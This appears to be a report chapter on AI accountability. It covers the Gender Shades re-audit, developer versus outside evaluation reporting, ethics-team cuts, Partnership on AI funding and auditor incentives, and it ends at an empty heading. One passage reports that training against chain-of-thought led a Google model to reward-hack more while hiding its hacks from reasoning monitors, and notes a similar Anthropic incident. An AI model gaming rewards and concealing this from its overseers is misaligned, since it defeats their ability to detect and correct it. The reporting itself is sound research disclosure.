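Gender Shades cannot show what the companies already knew. They may have made a poor choice about what to examine, by never comparing results by skin colour, or about what to fix, by making that comparison and releasing the products anyway.

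### What happened after the audit

For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether publicity had changed anything. They also tested two companies Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and the small face recognition company Kairos.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
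|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. IBM took 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190. Their products also became more accurate overall, so the companies did not have to give up accuracy to treat groups more equally. Since they made such large improvements in months, the earlier errors were probably due more to a lack of attention than to technical difficulty.

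In 2018, Amazon's product misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women almost as often as IBM's had before the first audit. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, and neither did Kairos's. Amazon disputed the results, arguing that classifying gender is different from recognising a particular person and that the researchers had used an outdated version.

This comparison supports the view that naming companies makes them repair their products, but it is not a controlled experiment. There were only two unnamed companies, and they were not chosen at random. The researchers picked Amazon because it was promoting its technology to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. Neither had a 2017 score, so both might also have been improving. The named companies might have planned their updates before they heard of the audit, but IBM and Microsoft both referred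 to Gender Shades when they announced theirs, which makes coincidence less likely.

IBM's response also shows how much the choice of measure matters. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. The rates differed because IBM counted only the results in which its software was more than 99% confident. That might be reasonable if customers discard every less confident result, but otherwise it leaves out the cases where mistakes are most likely. Diakopoulos writes that a strong audit is clear about the thresholds it uses.

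The repairs were narrow, and a company can fix what an audit measured while leaving related faults in place. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM's repair work also created a new problem, because the company built a more diverse dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to be included.

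IBM and Microsoft both responded to the audit by citing their involvement in PAI as a source of future accountability. But membership obliges them to do very little, and it was outside researchers who found the fault.

### Company reports and outside studies

Gender Shades covers one type of product. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, the survey of foundation models discussed earlier, is broader. Its final version compares developers' release reports with 248 later sources, most of them produced entirely by outsiders.

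The researchers scored each source on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. A source got 0 if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

That gap is real but probably exaggerates the difference in effort. A developer that publishes nothing about bias gets a zero, while an academic who never studied bias is not in the sample. The researchers also included only peer-reviewed outside papers, and peer review tends to remove the vaguest ones. They scored how much detail a source gave, not whether its tests were sound, so the survey does not show that companies' published results were wrong or too favourable.

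The differences between subjects are more informative. These are averages for five developers' own reports:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
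| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Developers and outsiders both covered "sensitive content", which includes hate speech and violent or offensive images, relatively well. But only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A hateful reply from a chatbot can be on the news within hours, while few users ever learn what a data labeller earns, so this difference in coverage fits the idea that reputation makes companies careful mainly about faults the public can see.

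In ten interviews, developers gave similar explanations. One employee of a for-profit company said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that, "given the current political climate", bias was "something we downplay". Another said that companies publish nothing about their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

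The drop in environmental reporting is the strongest example of a deliberate choice, because companies had already shown they could do this reporting. The average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Different developers released models in those two quarters, but the researchers also found declines when they followed the same companies over time. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. The industry-wide trend in bias reporting is less clear, since the average score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

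Some gaps have more innocent causes. There are few reliable ways to evaluate privacy or labour conditions, and interviewees complained that designing new tests takes a lot of time.

The profit motive cannot explain everything either. In release reports, non-profit developers averaged 0.56, the same as companies. Universities averaged highest, at 0.77, and government developers averaged 0.36. A non-profit also wants people to admire its model, and may have fewer staff to test it. The conflict of interest comes partly from judging one's own work, whether or not the work makes money.

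A university can test a chatbot for bias, but only the developer knows how many labellers it hired, in which countries, and how much computing it used. The developer therefore has the most control over what is reported on the subjects nobody else can check.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

The conflict of interest can also affect the people who do the reviewing. By 2020 Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's ethical AI team, and they co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the energy the models use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google was developing such models itself.

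Late that year, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked for an explanation of who had objected and why, and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google did not meet certain conditions. Google ended her employment at once. Mitchell lost her job in February 2021. The two sides describe these events very differently:

| | Google's account | The researcher's account |
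|---|---|---|
| Gebru, December 2020 | Google accepted a resignation. The paper arrived for review a day before its deadline, although the rules required two weeks, and it ignored relevant research, for example on making models more efficient | Google fired her, and she had not resigned. Managers were censoring research and punishing her for criticising Google's record on diversity |
| Mitchell, February 2021 | Google fired her for breaking its conduct and security rules, including by moving confidential files and colleagues' private data out of the company | She had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequality and about how Google had treated Gebru |

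An academic conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. That weakens Google's argument about the paper's quality but does not refute it, since an employer can reasonably apply different standards from a conference. Mitchell's case is even harder to judge, because she could have broken a security rule and also been unpopular for her criticism, and the public does not have the evidence to tell which mattered more.

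The two disputes are evidence about how Google decided what to publish. Neither was about an audit of a product awaiting release, so they are not direct evidence that Google ignored such audits. Google could stop its employees from publishing under its name, and the researchers who objected had no independent body within the company to appeal to. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had asked for a positive tone in one paper. This suggests that Gebru's paper was not the only one to receive such scrutiny.

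### Cuts to ethics teams

Several companies have closed or shrunk whole teams that worked on the ethics of their products.

| Company | What it did | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, September 2022 | Disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people | Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company |
| Twitter, November 2022 | Dismissed almost all of its machine learning ethics team | Elon Musk had just bought the company and cut about half of all jobs |
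| Microsoft, March 2023 | Dismissed the remaining members of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020 | Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs, but kept its Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta, November 2023 | Split up its Responsible AI team | Meta moved most members to teams working on generative AI |

The cuts prove that such teams depend on executives who can abolish them, but not that the executives wanted to avoid bad news. Twitter dismissed people in almost every department. A company could also have good reasons to move ethics specialists into product teams, where they may hear about problems earlier, but they then report to the managers whose products they are supposed to question.

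There is better evidence of motive at Microsoft. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a 2022 meeting in which a vice president told the ethics and society team that senior leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Internal reviewers have to resist that kind of pressure. But Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company, and its sensitive-use reviews have continued. Losing this team may have weakened its checks on some products but not all.

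Counting such stories would not show how common the problem is. Journalists report it when a company dismisses a well-known critic, but not when a product team makes a change that a reviewer asked for, so the count could overstate the problem. They also don't report it when a reviewer gives in quietly or never raises a concern for fear of losing a job, so the count could understate it. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

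### Unwelcome findings that companies published

Companies sometimes publish embarrassing results about themselves. In September 2020 Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped photographs for previews seemed to prefer white faces to Black ones. Twitter replied that its tests before release had found no racial or gender bias. But in May 2021 its own researchers published a study which found that, when the software had to choose between two people, it favoured women over men by 8% and white people over Black people by 4%, relative to equal treatment.

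Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically and concluded that users should decide how to crop them. It also released the code and offered prizes to outsiders who could find more faults. The winner showed that the software ranked faces higher if they looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

This is a good example of how an internal team can work with outsiders. However, Twitter could remove the feature without losing much revenue, and its users had already made the problem public. The first internal test had either missed the bias or measured it in a way that made it look unimportant. The company looked again only after people complained.

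Amazon handled an unwelcome finding differently. It had trained an experimental tool, much like the CV tool, on past job applications so that it could score new ones. Its staff discovered that the tool marked down women, including applicants who mentioned activities such as a women's soccer league. Amazon tried to fix the tool and eventually abandoned it. Internal checking worked here, and Amazon has said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. But the public learned of the problem from Reuters in 2018, after the project had ended. Other companies building similar tools could have used the information sooner.

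Google more recently disclosed a fault that outsiders could hardly have found. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

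Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61% during training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often.

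This is an uncomfortable result for a company that relies on written reasoning to check its models, and other developers can learn from it. Publishing it also carried fairly little risk for Google, because the run was small and not part of any released model. The result also helped Google explain a policy it wanted to defend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

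One disclosure like this disproves the claim that companies always hide their mistakes, but working out what share a company publishes would require a full list of what its staff found. The Twitter and Google cases also don't show what a company would do if honesty meant withdrawing its most profitable product.

Admitting an error can also harm a company. Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview and was severely criticized for it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counted it as at least the second such incident at the company ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Such criticism may push Anthropic to be more careful, but it also gives other developers a reason to keep their mistakes private.

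## Is the Partnership on AI independent of the companies that fund it?

PAI's rules make it hard for a company to buy or veto a particular finding, but they leave companies more room to influence which subjects PAI studies and how far its recommendations go. Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025 and hold half the seats on its board. Critics have not shown that a funder dictated any of PAI's conclusions, but PAI took its firmest position on a product that its founding companies did not sell.

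PAI's independence matters because companies point to PAI as a check on their own conduct, as IBM and Microsoft did after the Gender Shades audit.

### Seats, findings and gifts

On its governance page, the Partnership on AI describes three main safeguards:

- Seats: the bylaws require as many directors from nonprofit organisations as from companies. PAI began with six of each, and Google and DeepMind share a seat.
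- Findings: directors approve the overall research plan but do not decide what an individual project concludes, even if its conclusions could hurt a founding company's profits.
- Gifts: a company's main contribution pays for PAI's general running costs, so the company cannot reserve it for a particular study.

The companies that first funded PAI have kept their board seats. An older copy of PAI's *Our Team* page lists directors from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, along with Intel and the bank Capital One. The nonprofit directors it lists include staff of the American Civil Liberties Union and two universities.

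For most of PAI's first decade, an employee of one of its original funders chaired its board. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was the founding chair, and Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him (Partnership on AI, 2023). Jatin Aythora, who runs research and development at the BBC, took over from Holland in March 2026. One of the two current vice-chairs comes from Capital One, and the other, Nicol Turner Lee, founded a research group called the AI Equity Lab.

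PAI also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which requires directors and senior staff to disclose any personal financial interest in a transaction that PAI is considering, according to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The policy would apply if PAI wanted to rent an office from a director, but it would not obviously require Microsoft's director to step aside while the board discussed whether to study something Microsoft sells.

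### Where the money comes from

The same tax return puts PAI's total revenue for 2024 at $9,023,889. Gifts made up $8.4 million of this, and most of the rest was rent. According to PAI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), 80% of that year's revenue came from companies, 14% from philanthropy and 6% from other sources. For 2025, PAI reported that 53% came from companies and 47% from philanthropy.

The large drop in companies' share of revenue could mean that companies gave less, that foundations gave more, or both. Companies gave about $7.2 million in 2024. If they gave the same amount in 2025, total revenue must have risen to about $13.6 million, with foundations giving $6.4 million. If total revenue stayed at $9 million, company gifts must have fallen to about $4.8 million. One large grant could also distort a single year's percentages, because US nonprofits usually record the full amount of a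 multi-year grant when the donor promises it.

Two recent foundation grants are public. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a joint fund whose founders include the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations. A year earlier, Ford alone gave the Partnership $100,000 for a plan to make AI developers more accountable, "with a focus on auditing, disclosure and standards" (Ford Foundation, *Core support for the Roadmap for an Accountable AI Ecosystem*, 2025).

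Foundations can influence PAI too. Ford's grant was for a specific project, which PAI allows because its rule on gifts covers only companies. Lori McGlinchey, who directs Ford's technology programme, joined PAI's board in 2024. But Ford does not sell AI systems, so it has less to lose if PAI recommends strict audits.

PAI's accounts also show how much it depends on donors giving again. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* collects its tax returns since 2017:

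| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Result ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

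PAI spent more than it received in every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell by more than half. Some of the decline was probably planned, since the founding companies had made multi-year grants at the start. By the end of 2024, PAI's net assets were about equal to one year of company gifts, so it could have kept up its spending for about a year if every company had stopped giving.

A few donors give PAI much more than the rest. PAI received $33.3 million in gifts between 2020 and 2024. Its tax return reports the total that large donors gave above a threshold of 2% of PAI's total support, or about $701,000 per donor over the five years. The amounts above the threshold came to $15.0 million, or 45% of all gifts. These donors' full share is larger, because that figure excludes the first $701,000 from each. If there were six of them, for example, they gave $19.2 million, or 58%. The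 return does not name them, and they could be foundations as well as companies.

### What a funder could still do

Suppose the CV company were a major donor to PAI, and PAI's staff were writing a critical report on hiring tools. The company could not order them to delete a finding, and its director could not vote on the report's conclusions. But it would have other options:

| Route of influence | What PAI's rules do | What remains possible |
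|---|---|---|
| Outvoting the nonprofits | Give both sides the same number of directors | Companies that vote together can block a plan that needs a majority |
| Changing a finding | Keep directors out of project decisions | Staff may soften a finding because they expect a funder to object |
| Paying for a helpful study | Keep companies' main gifts general | A company can make an extra gift for a named purpose |
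| Choosing subjects | Leave the research plan to the whole board | Company directors can oppose a subject before work on it begins |
| Weakening a recommendation | Let partners contribute but not dictate | A member can withhold agreement until the wording changes |
| Withdrawing money | Ask company partners to contribute every year | A company can leave and stop paying |

A company cannot use a general gift to pay for a particular conclusion, but it can stop giving if it dislikes one. A project grant usually commits the donor to pay for agreed work, whereas a yearly donor can reconsider each year after seeing what PAI has published. This puts pressure on PAI even if the company makes no threat, because PAI's managers already know how large its gift is.

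Control over which subjects PAI studies is harder to detect than control over its findings, because a study that never starts leaves nothing to examine. PAI's 2024 tax return still listed fairness, transparency and accountability as a current focus, but by 2026 the research areas on its website no longer included it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the staff, the board or a lack of money ended that work.

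Microsoft has paid for a body that advises on PAI's choice of subjects. In December 2024 the Partnership on AI (2024) announced a gift from the company for the SAIGE Fund, which would support a group of outside experts and "inform PAI's agenda-setting". The rule on general gifts applies only to a company's "primary" funding, so it does not prevent this gift. When the experts' council began work in 2025, PAI presented it as a way to keep PAI's work independent and rigorous. The council may well do that, and there is no sign that Microsoft picked its members, but a funder of PAI is still paying for one of the checks on PAI's independence.

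The search for consensus can favour companies even if nobody abuses it, because a deadlock benefits whichever side prefers things as they are. Any member can hold out for weaker wording, and a nonprofit for stronger, but if they fail to agree, PAI publishes no recommendation and companies can carry on selling the product.

### Access Now's resignation

The human rights organisation Access Now joined PAI in 2019, already arguing that ethical principles were only a first step and that governments also needed to create and enforce binding rules. It left in October 2020, after about a year.

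In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI. Access Now "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI would never support one.

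The complaint about companies' attitudes is the more serious one for PAI, because PAI's purpose is to improve what companies do. It comes from Access Now, which took part in PAI and had no obvious reason to want it to fail. But Access Now was a member for only a year and could not have seen every conversation between PAI's staff and a company. The disagreement about a ban is weaker evidence of company control, because a fully independent body with members on both sides might also have failed to agree on one.

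### The charge of ethics washing

Other critics think industry-funded ethics work does harm even when the people doing it are sincere. In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused technology companies of "ethics washing", or funding debates about ethics to appear to be acting and so delay real regulation. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported that Metzinger wanted universities to take over the debate from the industry.

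Rodrigo Ochigame applied this argument to PAI in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame had worked as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member, and distinguished three ways to govern a technology:

1. No binding law, only voluntary principles.
2. Moderate laws that require technical adjustments but do not seriously reduce profits.
3. Laws that restrict or ban the technology.

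According to Ochigame, companies accept voluntary principles and moderate laws but oppose restrictions, and they promote "ethical AI" because it keeps discussion away from bans. For instance, people debating how to make facial recognition less biased take for granted that police will use it.

Ochigame's main evidence about PAI concerns S.B. 10, the California bill on pretrial risk assessment. In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to help write a statement to the state's Judicial Council. Ochigame and three colleagues at the Media Lab objected to the draft. Their research had led them to oppose pretrial risk assessment tools altogether, while the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. Joichi Ito, then the lab's director, privately complained that PAI would "water down stuff we try to say". The researchers urged Ito to leave PAI, but the lab stayed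 and was still listed as a partner in 2025.

The Intercept's article is the most detailed public account of how PAI drafted a text, and it quotes emails written at the time. It also contains evidence against its own conclusion. One colleague wrote that no nonprofit, including the ACLU and MIT, "has any power in PAI". But Carol Rose, who led the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, was one of PAI's directors that year. PAI's staff also changed the statement after the criticism, adding that many experts think nobody should lose their liberty because of a score alone, without an individual hearing. The Intercept calls this a "meek concession", but the point became central to PAI's 2019 report on these tools.

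*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares PAI with a research council that US tobacco companies set up in 1954. By 1986 the council had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to subjects unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Tobacco companies later cited the funding in court as proof that they had acted responsibly.

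The tobacco comparison shows how a funder can benefit from sound research that avoids the most damaging questions. But lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their motives, and Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents about technology companies. They say explicitly that they do not claim those companies intend to distort research. They also admit to choosing tobacco partly because readers react badly to it. Their evidence that nonprofits lack power in PAI is the email that Ochigame quoted, so it adds no independent support.

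The two researchers would prefer to cut most ties between companies and the people who study them, because disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. For PAI, that would mean giving up its basic method of persuading companies by working with them. An organisation without company members would be more independent, but companies might find it easier to ignore.

### The reply from PAI's director

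Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director until January 2021, responded to Access Now in an interview with VentureBeat (2020). Lyons said changing an industry takes time and PAI had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons also said PAI was "already starting to see evidence" of better choices by its corporate members, and expected more over the following year.

Lyons cited as evidence a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos), which PAI oversaw and in which Facebook and Microsoft took part. Lyons also said PAI's work on fairness, transparency and accountability had influenced how some companies handled these problems internally, but declined to name the companies.

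Nobody can check an improvement at an unnamed company, although PAI is reasonable to protect confidential conversations, since companies might otherwise not discuss their faults. Taking part in a contest is also a low standard, because a company can help detect other people's deepfakes without changing how it tests its own products for bias. Lyons could have been right about these effects, but gave outsiders little reason to believe in them.

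PAI had published an educational resource on facial recognition for policymakers and the public, but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Lyons said that PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact, and that it may not be in the best position to take a side on every question.

### Pretrial tools and facial recognition

If company funding limits what PAI recommends, PAI should be bolder about products its funders do not sell. Four subjects allow a rough test:

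| Subject | Founding companies' interest | What PAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk tools | None of PAI's major companies sold them, according to The Intercept | Said that courts should not detain anyone without an individual hearing |
| Facial recognition | All five founders worked in this market | Published educational material but took no position on its use |
| Market power | A US House subcommittee had just called Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google monopolies | Had no research or steering committee on how AI concentrates power in these companies, as of October 2020 |
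| Foundation models | Google, Meta, Microsoft and others build or sell them | Wrote guidance for developers and later criticised their disclosure as "uneven" |

The contrast between pretrial tools and facial recognition fits the critics' theory, but PAI could also have stayed neutral on facial recognition just because its members disagreed. They included the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans on the technology, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which were among its best-known sellers.

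However, PAI's experts also disagreed about pretrial tools, and PAI still recommended what most of them could accept. It could have tried the same with facial recognition, for example by recommending that police never arrest someone because of a match alone. The difference suggests that members' business interests affected what PAI was willing to recommend, though two cases are too few to be sure.

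PAI's work on foundation models counts against the broader claim that it protects its funders' products from criticism. These models are among the companies' most valuable products, and PAI has publicly criticized how developers report their effects. But PAI has advised companies to release models more carefully and disclose more, which they can do while continuing to sell them. Its work on the EU's code of practice is also limited evidence of independence, since Ochigame's theory allows for companies to accept moderate regulation. A recommendation to withdraw or ban a major product sold by PAI's funders would be much stronger evidence.

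Other pressures can lead companies to change their practices on subjects where PAI takes no position. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to the police.

### Which members have gone?

By late 2020 PAI had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits or similar groups, including Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch. None of those three is on PAI's 2025 list, and neither is Access Now. The list still includes the ACLU, the research institute Data & Society, and two other early members, UNICEF and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

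Companies have dropped off the list as well. In September 2019, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2019) announced that it was working with PAI, but it is missing from the 2025 list. Access Now explained its departure in a letter, but the reasons for the other absences are unknown, so those absences are not evidence that anyone else left in protest.

The number of nonprofit members is a poor measure of how much criticism companies face inside PAI. The 2025 membership list includes eight grant-making organisations that were not on the 2024 list, among them the Ford and MacArthur foundations and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Like Amnesty, they count as nonprofits, but most don't campaign against particular technologies.

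### Has PAI changed what its members do?

Lyons asked for more time, and PAI has since published more evidence, including the 16 case studies from 2024 on its framework for AI-generated media. Adobe, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that wrote them. PAI required supporters of the framework to write these case studies, so it can impose at least some duties on organisations that volunteer for a project. In PAI's annual report, a policy researcher at OpenAI called the framework "beneficial".

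These case studies are more informative than unnamed examples because readers can compare them with the companies' products. But the organisations chose what to describe and cannot easily show what they would have done without PAI. Google DeepMind's adoption of PAI's advice on data labelling has the same limitation.

Neither PAI's last two annual reports nor the critics discussed here cite an independent study of whether joining PAI changes a company's behaviour, and there may not be one. Simply comparing members with other companies would not be enough, because companies that already care about these problems may be more likely to join. A better study would record what companies did before PAI published a guideline, then check members and similar non-members a year or two later. Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up to Gender Shades made a similar comparison using only products already on sale.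 Documentation would be just as easy to study, since model cards are public, but measuring whether PAI changes what companies decide to release would require access to their records.

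## Does hiring an outside auditor remove the conflict?

Hiring an outside auditor does not remove the conflict if the company still chooses and pays the auditor. In the best experiment on this question, pollution auditors in India often filed false reports for the factories that hired them. They became far more honest when someone else assigned, paid and checked them. AI auditing has adopted few of those changes. New arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI give outsiders much more access, but the companies still choose the outsiders and can withhold some of their findings.

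### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to get outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

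Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Yet the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

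Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
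| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | A fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the usual arrangement. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what a second team measured at the same place soon afterwards. These figures cover all the pollutants and follow from the study's estimates:

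| | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the second team | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. Auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while the second team found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Some plants were cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors invented readings to save the cost of measuring as well as to please clients.

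Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, which differed in who chose the firm, who paid it and whether anyone checked its work. These firms were much less likely to report a passing result when the plant had not hired them, so the improvement can't be explained just by better firms joining the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to respond to honest audits. The regulator usually threatened to close a plant or ordered its electricity cut off when it exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but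 seldom went that far for small violations.

The researchers changed everything at once, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor can take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checks the readings, and checks are less effective if plants can still choose a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not test it separately. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people checking them.

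Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes. But 3ie found that by 2019 the regulator had not introduced repeat measurements at the plants. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have played a part. The state's permanent system therefore lacks one of the features that made the trial work, so it may not perform as well.

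### Would this work for AI?

Like a factory in Gujarat, a company that hires an auditor for its CV-screening tool can look for a lenient one, and an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues think that every market for third-party audits has this problem. In every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. But they warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

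AI audits are harder to check than chimney measurements, which should be similar whichever technician takes them. Two honest auditors of the CV tool could choose different fairness metrics and reach opposite conclusions. A public body could solve part of this problem by specifying the metric and the data, so that a second auditor could repeat the calculation. That would work well for selection rates, but less well for an open question such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

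Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the sample. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and each would need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must invest a lot in understanding the client. A body that assigned AI auditors could also use longer assignments and restrict sensitive work to auditors with good security.

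The biggest difference may be that Gujarat's audits were compulsory and its regulator could shut a plant down. Even there, roughly 30% of the plants in the study failed to submit an audit in a given year. An AI company that faces no such requirement can avoid a bad result by skipping the audit, and can often ignore a bad result if it gets one.

Reputation might do more to keep AI auditors honest, because a few well-known organisations do much of the work and a scandal would badly damage them. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives. But credit rating agencies in the United States were also few and well known, and companies that wanted a rating usually paid for it. Research on one agency found that the staff who monitored ratings after they were issued were more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them.

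### HireVue and Pymetrics

Hiring software gives a closer comparison, because two companies that sold it paid for outside audits and published the results in 2021.

An outside auditor can do honest work within a narrow scope while the client's publicity makes the result sound broader. HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated assessments, hired the audit firm of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for criticising unfair algorithms. HireVue then announced that its assessments had done well on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and disagreed with how HireVue presented it. The audit covered only assessments for people early in their careers, and it did not examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked. HireVue said at about the same time that it was dropping facial analysis.

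Pymetrics sold games that measured applicants' traits, which it compared with those of a client's successful employees. It gave researchers at Northeastern University access to its source code and paid for their audit. The researchers and Pymetrics employees jointly wrote a paper about the audit, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The software passed the audit, which examined whether it enforced the 80% rule on selection rates as the company claimed and looked for ways in which a mistake or a dishonest employee could defeat that safeguard.

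This was a stronger audit than most, since outsiders examined the code and published their method. But they did not test whether the games predicted job performance. A game that measured nothing useful could pass if it selected men and women at equal rates. Pymetrics and the auditors agreed on the questions beforehand, so the company kept some control over what the auditors examined, though not over their answers.

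### New York City's Local Law 144

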